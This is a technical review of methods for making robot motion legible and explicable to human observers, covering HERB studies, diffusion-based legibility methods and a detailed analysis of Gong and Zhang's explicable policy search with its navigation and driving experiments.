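The legible films helped people guess sooner. They averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable films and 2.5 expected from random guessing. The difference was significant ($p = 0.019$), but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The effect may have been small partly because HERB's two paths were close even by the formula, at 0.67 and 0.63. The benefit was weaker for the human arm. People who watched its legible reach were usually right but took longer to answer,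 perhaps because even a slightly odd human movement makes people hesitate.

The ratings of expectedness were less consistent. On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to what they expected. This advantage held for the dot and, according to Dragan and Srinivasa, for the human arm, although the printed $p$-value for the arm is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be another misprint. It did not hold for HERB, whose curved reach people found at least as expected as the straight one.

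To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to reach from the right because its big hand would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to reach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach straight and would move one joint at a time. A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

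These answers are about the robot's abilities, which belong to $M_H$. The formula needs the cost that the observer has in mind, and the straight-line assumption works for a dot but not for a machine whose abilities people have to guess. The viewers also only watched, whereas people in other studies interact with the robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) studies legible motion in joint work, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies it to shared control, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies it to passing in hallways.

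### Learning from reactions and guesses

When the cost function is missing, a robot can learn directly from people's behaviour. Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, had a humanoid robot reach for one of several coloured buttons while a person tried to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure which one the robot would choose. The robot was a Baxter, according to Grizou's project page, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*. It received a reward for finishing the joint task quickly and correctly, and it varied its movements and kept the changes that raised the reward. Movements that revealed the goal earlier let the person start earlier, so the robot learned legible reaches even though legibility was not an explicit part of the reward.

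The study compared the robot's movements before and after learning, with thirty people providing both the training signal and the test. Movements learned with one person were also more legible to others, which suggests that the robot did not just adapt to one partner's habits. How well the learning carried over to other people depended on how the researchers represented the robot's policy. The method should not need a separate limit on exaggeration, because a movement that makes people suspect a malfunction also makes them slower to press. However, a person has to sit through the trials, including the early ones in which the robot is still hard to read.

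*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) learns the observer model instead of the movement. Researchers who test legible motion usually show people a path and ask them to guess the goal, so the share of people who pick each goal can serve as a label for that path. SLOT-V's neural network takes a position relative to a goal and scores how strongly passing through that position suggests the goal. The program adds up the scores along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax, the formula that also links rewards to choices in preference-based reinforcement learning. Training brings these probabilities closer to the labels. Because the network scores one goal at a time, it can handle scenes with more or fewer objects than those it was trained on.

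In the experiments, however, Wallkötter and colleagues computed the labels instead of collecting them from people. They generated 100,000 random paths for a simulated arm above a table with cubes, and labelled them using four formulas that other researchers had written by hand. One was the legibility formula of Dragan's group, and another applied it to the scene as it looks from the observer's viewpoint. The baseline was T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from rankings of pairs. In scenes with four or eight cubes, numbers not used in training, SLOT-V's accuracy ranged from 89% to nearly 100% depending on the formula, and T-REX's from 75% to 86%. A ranking contains less information than a probability for every goal, which may explain part of the gap.

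This shows that the network is flexible enough to represent the existing observer models, but not that it can learn what people expect of HERB. A network that imitated the straight-line formula perfectly would repeat the formula's mistake. Collecting the right labels would also take a lot of work. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many to label by hand, and T-REX needed ten times as many.

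### Legible policies when outcomes are uncertain

An arm in these experiments goes where the program sends it, but in other tasks a robot's actions may fail or have random effects. *Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2024) extends legibility to such tasks, using Markov decision processes. A program computes the training reward from the list of possible goals, without data from people. An action gets a higher reward when it points more strongly to the real goal in the state where the robot takes it. If the observer judged single steps as in the example with two goals, the exaggerated step would receive 0.89 and the direct one 0.73. The reward depends only on the present state and action, so standard methods can find the best policy without tracking everything the observer has seen.

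In a task with several steps, the order of the steps can also reveal the goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), which extends the approach to teams, gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one partner first collects every piece of the frame, the other can tell that they are building the frame and start on the drawers. This would take longer to become clear if the first partner fetched each piece only when it was needed.

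Faria and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones in several simulated scenarios of varying complexity and found that it had advantages and was still practical to compute. They also found that a program that infers a reward function from demonstrations learned better from legible policies than from optimal behaviour. This makes sense because an efficient opening that suits several goals gives a program, like a person, little evidence of which goal is intended. Besides the simulations, they had people watch a mobile robot that followed a legible policy and try to infer its goal.

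### Imitating the clearest demonstrations

Recent methods start from recordings of many different ways to do a task. For example, when people steer a robot arm to one of two blocks, some move it straight there and others swing it wide. *Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) trains a diffusion model on the actions in such recordings and the goal each recording reached. Nobody has to label the recordings for legibility or write a cost function. The model generates a movement by starting with random noise and repeatedly subtracting the part it predicts to be noise.

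Legibility enters when the robot acts. The model makes three noise predictions, one for the real goal $g^{*}$, one for the other goal $g^{-}$ and one with no goal given, and combines them as

$$\bar{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(g^{*}) - \alpha w\,\epsilon(g^{-}) - (1 - \alpha)\,w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$$

On the physical robot, $w$ started at 5 and $\alpha$ was 0.9, so the program took 6 times the prediction for the real goal, then subtracted 4.5 times the prediction for the other goal and 0.5 times the prediction without a goal. This pushes the movement towards whatever distinguishes the two goals. The program halved $w$ after each batch of actions. If $w$ stayed high throughout, the robot could drift into positions unlike any in the recordings and fail to recover. Halving $w$ kept the robot reliable and put the most emphasis on the early movement, where it helps an observer.

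The main baseline was Diffusion Policy, which is the same model with $w = 0$. A second set of tests used a simulated kitchen where the robot had to handle several objects, and the two possible goals differed in one of them. The robot scored higher the earlier it handled the object unique to its goal, and scored 0 if it first handled the object unique to the other goal.

| Task | Average recording | Diffusion Policy | Legibility Diffuser |
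| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two blocks, physical robot | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Two blocks, simulation | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Kitchen, easy | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Kitchen, medium | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen, hard | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Bronars and colleagues report that all the differences from the baselines are significant, and the robot completed the block tasks as often as before. In the hard kitchen task, Legibility Diffuser did no better than the average recording. The recordings followed a fixed order in which the object that would have revealed the robot's goal came late, so the model had no example of someone going straight to it.

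No person judged any of these movements, even those of the physical robot. For the blocks, the score divides the distance from the other block at each step by the number of that step, adds up the results, and rescales the total so that the most legible recording gets 1. Since every step adds something, a slow path can score higher than a quick one of the same shape. A path that strays much too far also scores well, although the experiments with the dot suggest that people would then stop believing in either goal. The score of 1.14 is therefore not evidence that people would find the movement clearer than the best recording.

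### Adjustable legibility

A robot doesn't always need to be as legible as possible. If only one object is within reach, a wide swing to signal the goal wastes time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents Legibility Modulator, which has a legibility setting that ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous movement to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model generates a path with the requested legibility, and a second turns the path into actions.

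The training signal comes from a formula. The researchers generated curves of many shapes between the start and the goal and computed, for each point on a curve, the probability that a robot at that point is heading for the real goal. A goal's probability falls with its distance from the robot, following a normal distribution. Early points count more, as in the 2013 score. The curves were then ranked, and the rank became the setting on the dial. A setting of 0 is the middle of the ranking, which need not be the path that people expect, although Shi and colleagues describe it as the most predictable movement.

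The researchers compared Legibility Modulator with Diffusion Policy, Legibility Diffuser and the most legible training curves. With the dial at 1, it performed about the same as Legibility Diffuser. For one of the two blocks in the three-dimensional simulation, Legibility Modulator had a distance score of 3.88, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser, 3.05 for Diffusion Policy and 3.94 for the most legible training curves. All the methods reached the block every time. As the researchers turned the dial from −1 to 1, the movements changed smoothly from ambiguous to clear by their own formula.

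All of this work was done in simulation and evaluated only with formulas. The normal distributions also bring back the original problem with exaggeration, because the log-odds again grow steadily as the robot moves away from the other goal. In practice the curves can't extend indefinitely, because the researchers bounded the points that shape them. These bounds serve the same purpose as $\beta$, but nobody has tested with observers where they should be set.

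With a dial, someone still has to decide how legible the robot should be in each scene. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automate a simpler version of that decision in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their program draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the scene counts as ambiguous and the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes the efficient path. Two small networks supply these styles, one trained on the most legible fifth of 200 simulated demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth, while the underlying diffusion model stays unchanged.

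Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared the program with Diffusion Policy and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser, on a simulated arm and a simulated wheeled robot. They found that the program made movements more legible in ambiguous scenes and kept them efficient elsewhere. They again measured distance from the other goal, now combined with path length. The ellipse accounts for where the goals are but not for what the observer believes about the robot, so an observer who expects HERB to reach around an object could find the "efficient" path the more puzzling one.

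## How can a robot learn what people expect from their comparisons?

Most methods for legible movement start from a formula for what observers expect, but people's answers about HERB show how wrong such a formula can be. Explicable policy search, which Gong and Zhang published in 2022, instead learns people's expectations by asking them to compare short clips. The designer supplies only the engineered reward $r_R$, and the robot learns its own dynamics $T_R$ by trial and error. Unlike the planners for explicable tasks, the method allows for random outcomes and continuous movement. A 2021 workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, already contained the central idea that one learned reward can stand in for both what people believe about the robot and what they want from it.

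### Comparing two distributions of behaviour

When outcomes are random, one policy can produce many different trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. The observer doesn't expect a single trajectory either, but finds some more probable than others. Let $p_R(\tau)$ be the probability that the robot produces trajectory $\tau$, and $p_H(\tau)$ the probability that the observer gives it. Gong and Zhang look for the policy

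$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_R}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_R \,\|\, p_H)$$

The first term is the expected return. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\ln(p_R(\tau)/p_H(\tau))$ over the trajectories that the robot produces. For example, an observer might expect a drone to zigzag six times in ten and to fly a curve otherwise. If the drone zigzags nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. If it flies the curve nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.55. The explicability score is minus the divergence, so it is highest, at 0, when the two distributions match.

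Gong and Zhang considered a simpler score, the average probability that the observer assigns to the robot's trajectories. A drone could maximise that score by always zigzagging, even though the observer expects a curve four times in ten, and its divergence would then be 0.51. Gong and Zhang argue that each behaviour should appear as often as the observer expects, but someone who watches a single flight can't tell whether it does.

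The divergence also ignores how similar two trajectories look. A zigzag that resembles the expected straight flight scores well only if the observer's model makes it fairly probable. Gong (2022) calls probability and similarity equally important in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, a dissertation that describes the method at greater length, and Gong and Zhang leave combining them to future work. The divergence becomes infinite if the robot does something the observer considers impossible, so the mathematics works only for observers who give every behaviour the robot can produce at least a small probability.

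### Why one surrogate reward is enough

The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each choice of action and one for each outcome:

$$p_R(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t T_R(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$$p_H(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the policy that the observer expects the robot to follow. The starting distribution $\rho$ is the same in both models, so it cancels in the ratio. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

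$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_R}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log T_H + \log \pi_H - \log T_R - \log \pi\big)\Big]$$

The robot knows its policy $\pi$ and can estimate $T_R$. The two unknowns are the observer's believed dynamics $T_H$ and expected policy $\pi_H$. The observer's reward $r_H$ doesn't appear separately, because it affects the expected trajectories only through $\pi_H$. Since the unknowns enter only as a sum of logarithms, the robot can learn that sum as a single surrogate reward:

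$$u_H(s_t, a_t) = \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose one observer thinks the drone has a 50% chance of turning and that a turn has a 20% chance of taking it where it ends up. The combined probability is 0.1, so the surrogate reward is $u_H = \ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. The reward is the same for another observer who gives the turn a 10% chance but is certain it would take the drone there. The robot doesn't need to know whether the action or its outcome was surprising, so it can avoid learning the observer's belief and wish separately.

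The choice formula of preference-based reinforcement learning connects $u_H$ to people's answers. If $u_H$ is the logarithm of a probability, summing it over a clip and taking the exponential gives the probability of the whole clip, given where it starts. The formula therefore assumes that people choose clips in proportion to how probable they find them. If an observer gives one clip a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, the formula predicts they will choose the first as more expected 75% of the time.

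### Two terms for randomness

The two remaining logarithms, $-\log T_R$ and $-\log \pi$, become entropies when the program averages them. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is 0 when the result is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a fair coin. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_R}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_R + \lambda\big(u_H + \mathcal{H}_{T_R} + \mathcal{H}_{\pi}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

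This is an approximation, because the divergence did not contain the discount factor $\gamma$. Gong and Zhang discount every term so that they can treat the whole bracket as one reward. As a result, later surprises count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a surprising move ten steps ahead has about 35% of the weight of one now.

The policy entropy $\mathcal{H}_{\pi}$ is a standard term in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where it encourages a robot to keep trying different actions. The less common environment entropy $\mathcal{H}_{T_R}$ raises the score of places where actions have more random outcomes. Gong and Zhang explain that the robot's choice of action matters less in such places, so its trajectory may match the expected one even if its policy doesn't.

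The environment entropy also offsets a penalty within $u_H$. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the observer knows this, each outcome has $\log T_H = -0.69$. The entropy adds 0.69, so the randomness has no net effect. If the observer instead thinks that one outcome has a 90% chance, the average of $\log T_H$ is −1.20 and the net effect is −0.51. With the exact surrogate reward, randomness alone can therefore never make a place more rewarding.

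However, a learned $u_H$ may not have the right scale. If it gives icy and dry roads the same score, the entropy term still adds a bonus for the ice, so the robot has a reason to drive there that is unrelated to expectations. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) drops both entropy terms because each would need a further scaling parameter. The robot then aims for the most expected trajectory it can produce instead of matching the whole distribution.

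### The training loop

Gong and Zhang adapt a procedure from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds and trained a network to predict the reward for everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's behaviour. Explicable policy search keeps this procedure but adds the learned reward to the designer's reward. It repeats the following steps:

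1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. A neural network learns $T_R$ from the stored data. It predicts the next state as a normal distribution, whose spread gives the environment entropy.
3. The program selects pairs of clips for which it is unsure of the answer, and people say which clip in each pair is more expected.
4. Another network fits $u_H$ to all the answers so far, using the same logarithmic penalty as preference-based reinforcement learning. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until people have judged a set number of pairs.
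5. The program recalculates the surrogate reward for all the stored data.
6. Once there is enough data, an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic updates the policy.

Selecting uncertain pairs is meant to save people's time, because the program learns little from answers it can already predict. To find these pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse in some tasks. Gong and Zhang picked the pairs by hand for their driving study with real people.

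The recalculation in step 5 comes from *PEBBLE* (2021), which improved preference-based learning by relabelling all past experience whenever the reward model changed. Soft Actor-Critic learns partly from old data. If people's latest answers have lowered the score of sharp turns, the drone's earlier sharp turns need the new score too, or the policy would learn from two contradictory rewards. Soft Actor-Critic trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their long-term return. It suits this objective because its own objective already includes the policy entropy.

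All the clips come from the robot's own behaviour, so people compare only behaviours that are possible in $M_R$. In strong wind, they might never see the straight flight they expect, but the robot can still learn from their answers whether the zigzag or the curve is closer to it. Using the robot's own behaviour avoids the infeasible plans that planning directly in $M_H$ can produce. However, $u_H$ can be badly wrong about behaviour unlike anything in the clips. Collecting new clips as the policy changes reduces this risk.

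### How λ changes the choice of route

The effect of the reconciliation factor $\lambda$ is easiest to see without the entropy terms and discounting. Suppose the robot can take one of two routes:

| | Task reward | Surrogate reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 10 | −4 | $10 - 4\lambda$ |
| Route B | 8 | −1 | $8 - \lambda$ |

Route A is better for the task, but route B is more expected. Their totals are equal when $2 = 3\lambda$, so the robot switches to B once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A's total is 8 and B's is 7.5. At $\lambda = 1$, A's total is 6 and B's is 7.

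The switching point also depends on the scale of $u_H$. If every surrogate reward were twice as large, the robot would switch at 1/3 instead of 2/3, even though people's ranking of the two routes had not changed. Doubling $u_H$ can change the best policy because the program adds it to a task reward with its own scale. In preference-based learning that uses only the learned reward, doubling that reward does not change the best policy.

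### Is the surrogate reward unique?

Gong and Zhang claim that exactly one $u_H$ makes the choice formula reproduce the observer's distribution over trajectories. Their proof relies on trajectories of different lengths. If $u_H$ contained an extra constant $c$ at every step, the total would be off by $c$ for a one-step trajectory and by $2c$ for a two-step trajectory. A single overall constant can't correct both errors unless $c = 0$.

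The training data may not contain this information. Preference-based methods usually compare clips of equal length, so a constant $c$ per step adds the same amount to both totals and cancels, and no number of such comparisons can reveal it. Comparing clips of different lengths could reveal it in principle, but the theory would then require people to judge a longer clip less expected simply because it contains more steps, which they are unlikely to do.

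Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why the missing constant matters. If a robot receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, its best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step turns the reward into +1, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Both rewards predict the same preference between any two clips of equal length. The problem disappears if every run lasts the same number of steps, which is one reason researchers often fix the length in advance.

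In the example with two routes, suppose A takes four steps and B takes eight. Adding a constant of −1 per step changes the surrogate rewards to −8 for A and −9 for B. Route A is then better on both counts, so the robot never switches to B, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique $u_H$ might require comparing every possible pair of trajectories, which isn't feasible. Their program instead clips the learned values to a fixed range and normalises them. Christiano and colleagues also normalise, shifting the average reward to 0 and fixing the standard deviation, because their comparisons don't determine where the zero should be. Normalising makes training more stable but doesn't recover the missing constant. Suppose each of route A's four steps has a surrogate reward of −1 and each of route B's eight steps has −0.125, which gives the original totals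 of −4 and −1. Shifting the average over all twelve steps to 0 moves the switching point from 0.67 to 0.43, and then scaling the standard deviation to 1 moves it to 0.18.

Normalising the surrogate reward to an average of 0 can also reward the robot for taking longer than anyone expects. When there is a finite number of states and actions, the logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so adding steps can never make a trajectory more probable. After normalisation, some steps have a positive surrogate reward, and the robot can gain by adding more of them.

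The claim has another gap when outcomes are random. Gong and Zhang's network receives only the current state and action, but $\log T_H$ also depends on the next state. Suppose an observer is sure that the drone will choose the straight heading, and believes it then has a 99% chance of moving ahead and a 1% chance of blowing off course. The correct surrogate reward is about −0.01 if it moves ahead and −4.6 if it blows off course, but the network must return the same value in both cases because the state and action are the same.

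The policy depends only on the average. If the wind really blows the drone off course nine times in ten, that average is about −4.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies such ambiguities in general. Several rewards can fit the same data, however much there is, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same policy. Moving reward from one possible next state to another does not change the policy as long as the average for the action stays the same. However, fitting people's choices does not give exactly the right average. If people compared this step many times with a step whose surrogate reward is −2, the best-fitting value would be about −3.7 instead of −4.1.

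So $u_H$ usefully ranks behaviour by how expected it is, but the learned values are not the log-probabilities from the derivation. The difference matters more when deciding how much task reward to give up for a more expected route than when choosing between routes of similar length.

### Assumptions about the observer

Gong and Zhang assume that observers are noisily rational, meaning that they usually expect the best action according to $M_H$ but don't rule out worse ones. In a common version of this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's expected return minus that of the best action. In the earlier drone example, the straight heading had an expected return of 81 under $M_H$ and the curve had 65.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the observer gives the straight heading a probability of about 82% and the curve 18%. A larger $\beta$ makes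 the observer more confident that the robot will choose the better action.

According to Gong, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the observer has accurate beliefs and shares the designer's reward. This is only approximately true for a noisily rational observer, because such an observer expects occasional mistakes and a robot with a very large $\lambda$ would learn to make them.

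The choice formula is also an assumption. Knox and colleagues criticise its usual form, in which people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would probably prefer its clip. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices were better predicted by regret, the total by which a clip's actions fall short of the best ones. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most methods still use the sum of rewards.

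This criticism applies less to explicable policy search, because $u_H$ is not meant to be a task reward. For a noisily rational observer, $\log \pi_H$ already depends on how far an action falls short of the best one in $M_H$. If the observer expects sensible driving, driving towards the wall therefore has a low surrogate reward before the crash.

People may still not answer as the formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that they could bring people's choices closer to an assumed formula by training people or showing them the quantities the formula uses. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When a follow-up experiment had people apply their training to a new task, the training for one of the formulas no longer worked, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. All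 these experiments asked people which clip they preferred, so the results don't establish how people decide which clip is more expected.

Explicable policy search also assumes that the observer knows the goal, sees both the robot's actions and their results, and only watches. The observer's beliefs must stay much the same while watching. Gong and Zhang consider this reasonable for ingrained biases but not for missing information, which people can pick up as they watch. Their own drone example involves missing information. An observer who didn't know about the wind might notice it after seeing the drone struggle for a minute, and their earlier answers would then describe expectations they no longer have.

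Gong and Zhang set $\lambda$ by hand for each task and tried values from 0 to 3 in simulated navigation. Low values gave behaviour close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and high values gave behaviour close to what the simulated observer expected. Hanni and colleagues object that $\lambda$ is hard to interpret because it combines quantities on different scales. They also object that no positive value guarantees that the robot will complete its task, since a large enough gain in explicability can always outweigh a loss of task reward.

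## Does explicable policy search beat ordinary reinforcement learning?

Gong and Zhang compared explicable policy search with three existing methods in simulated navigation, and with two of those methods in a driving study with people. Ordinary reinforcement learning should earn the most task reward, because that is all it maximises. The important questions are how much task reward the robot gives up to behave as people expect, and whether people like the result.

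### The three baselines

One baseline is Soft Actor-Critic trained on the engineered reward $r_R$ alone. Explicable policy search uses the same algorithm to update its policy, so the baseline is roughly explicable policy search with $\lambda = 0$.

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, the method of Christiano and colleagues, uses only the reward it learns from comparisons between clips. In these tests, the comparisons were about which clip was more expected, so the method learned to meet expectations whether or not that suited the task.

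Policy shaping combines two policies instead of two rewards. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed it as a more effective way to use human feedback than turning the feedback into rewards. Gong and Zhang trained one policy with each of the other two baselines and multiplied them. In the formula that *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) gives for policy shaping, the program multiplies the two probabilities of each action and divides by the sum of the products:

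$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_1(a' \mid s)\,\pi_2(a' \mid s)}$$

Multiplying the policies works well when both are noisy guesses at the same answer. If each gives an action a probability of 0.8, the products are 0.64 for that action and 0.04 for the alternative, so the combined probability rises to 0.94. But if one policy is (0.1, 0.9) and the other is (0.9, 0.1), both products are 0.09 and the combined policy is (0.5, 0.5), even though each policy strongly favours one action. A robot that chooses randomly between two routes at every step may never get far along either.

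Gong and Zhang write that this tie occurs for any $\lambda$, which is true if $\lambda$ multiplies a policy, because it then cancels. Using $\lambda$ as an exponent would break the tie. For example, squaring the second policy's probabilities gives products of 0.081 and 0.009, which normalize to 0.9 and 0.1. Gong and Zhang concede in their supplement that a weight might have a similar effect in policy shaping, but they report no test of one. Even a weighted product would have a weakness that adding rewards avoids, because each policy was trained as if it alone would choose every later action.

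### Pits, ice and sand

In the four navigation tasks, the robot starts in the upper left corner of a 7 × 7 area and chooses a speed and direction for each move. Random noise disturbs the moves. The robot earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 100 for entering a pit and 1 for every step, and receives a further reward for progress. A program simulates an observer who has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics but the same reward function as the robot, so the tests don't cover disagreements about what is desirable.

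In tasks 1 and 2, the observer wrongly believes that the robot is more likely to fall into the pit when it moves close by. In tasks 3 and 4, an icy road and a sandy road lead to the goal. The observer thinks the robot slips on ice and copes easily with sand, but the robot handles ice well. In task 3 the robot easily gets stuck on sand, while in task 4 sand only slows it down.

The average returns over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

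| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable policy search | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.07 (2.43) | 96.80 (1.16) | 92.37 (1.80) |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.47 (2.77) | 93.27 (2.03) |
| Preferences alone | 74.51 (29.92) | 23.28 (43.71) | −50.76 (56.49) | 26.52 (49.02) |
| Policy shaping | 93.91 (3.55) | 95.55 (3.17) | −178.76 (63.88) | 90.11 (14.79) |

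Meeting the observer's expectations reduced performance only slightly. In tasks 1 and 2, Soft Actor-Critic took the shortest path past the pit, while explicable policy search made a detour and lost less than 2 points. The detour differed from both the shortest route and the one the observer expected. In task 4, the robot took the expected sandy road and lost 0.9 points. In task 3, where it would probably have got stuck on that road, it went against the expectation and took the icy one. Policy shaping failed to handle this conflict, and its return was worse than the penalty for falling into the pit.

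The contrast between tasks 3 and 4 is the desired result, but it depends on $\lambda$. Gong and Zhang tuned $\lambda$ by hand, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences from the baselines. The results therefore show that a suitable value exists for each task. If one value, fixed in advance, had produced both choices, the results would be better evidence that the robot can tell when to override an expectation.

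Explicable policy search surprisingly earned more than Soft Actor-Critic in task 3, although both took the icy road and Soft Actor-Critic was trained to maximise exactly this number. The gap of 2.33 is about eight standard errors, so the two trained policies really differ. But Gong and Zhang don't report how many times they trained each method, and another round of training might reverse the order. One possible explanation comes from a test with accurate simulated observers, where they found that the two methods earned similar returns but explicable policy search learned faster, because the surrogate reward gave it useful hints. In task 3 the hints about ice and sand were false, but the exaggerated fear of the pit may still have helped.

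### What the preference baseline lacked

Mistaken expectations can't fully explain why learning from preferences alone did so badly. In task 4 the expected road leads to the goal with little extra penalty, yet preferences alone averaged only 26.52. Gong and Zhang blame the difficulty of telling which steps deserve credit when a reward is rare or comes late. Their maps show that the surrogate reward in their own method was noisy too, but the noise did less damage because $r_R$ already led the robot to the goal and the surrogate reward only had to influence the route.

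The preference baseline was trained without $r_R$. Gong and Zhang explain that they could not give it or Soft Actor-Critic both kinds of signal because the formats differ. However, explicable policy search itself learns a reward from comparisons and adds it to $r_R$. A Soft Actor-Critic baseline that did the same would differ from explicable policy search only in lacking the environment entropy, since Soft Actor-Critic already includes the policy entropy. The experiments therefore support using both sources of reward, but they don't isolate the contribution of the environment entropy.

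### Why are the explicability scores positive?

The explicability score is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be above 0, yet most of the published scores are large positive numbers. The scores are 94.87, 92.10, 94.72 and 92.17 for explicable policy search, and 73.01, 20.94, −50.79 and 26.49 for preferences alone. They follow the returns closely. Gong and Zhang state that they computed the scores from the definition, using the simulated observers' models, but they don't explain the positive values in the paper or its supplement.

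One possible explanation is that the published number is the return minus the divergence. If so, subtracting each score from the matching return recovers the divergence, perhaps multiplied by some constant:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable policy search | 0.66 | 1.97 | 2.08 | 0.20 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 4.89 | 4.65 | 2.59 | 2.50 |
| Preferences alone | 1.50 | 2.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
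| Policy shaping | 4.74 | 4.89 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

None of the 16 differences is negative, as the explanation requires. They also fit the routes, since explicable policy search is close to Soft Actor-Critic in task 3, where it overrode the observer's expectation, and far below Soft Actor-Critic in task 4, where it followed it. However, the 0.00 for policy shaping is hard to believe, because it would mean an almost perfect match with the observer's whole distribution of trajectories.

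Gong and Zhang report that explicable policy search had the highest explicability score in every task. If the differences are divergences, that holds only for tasks 1 and 2, and using preferences alone came closer to expectations in the other two. That would not count against the method, which is meant to balance expectations against the task. If the differences are not divergences, it is unclear what the scores measure. The robot's routes are better evidence, because anyone can see that it kept away from the pit.

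### Braking on sleet

The driving study used a simulated highway, where a car followed another at the same speed until the one in front suddenly slowed down. Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to train the follower, and 14 passed a check based on a clip of a collision. These people first rated the importance of four features from 1 to 5. The mean ratings were 4.57 for distance to the car in front, 3.78 for lane following, 3.42 for average speed and 3.28 for speed relative to neighbouring cars. The ratings became the weights in $r_R$, so the "engineered" reward came from the participants.

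The participants then watched the car brake under normal conditions. They were told that it was now driving on a sleety day, and they chose the clip that best matched how they expected it to brake. Twelve of the 14 chose one in which the car slowed down effectively, although the simulated road was too slippery for that. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. But the participants had just seen the brakes work, and they could not know from the word "sleety" how slippery this road was. Their answers show a false belief about the simulator, which is enough for testing the method, but they are weaker evidence of a bias that people bring from real driving.

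The researchers trained the policy on the participants' comparisons, with $\lambda = 2.0$, then showed the resulting behaviour to new people and told them about the sleet. Eleven of these people gave valid ratings from 1 to 10.

| Method | What the car did | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable policy search | braked, then changed lane | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
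| Preferences alone | braked and stayed in its lane | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
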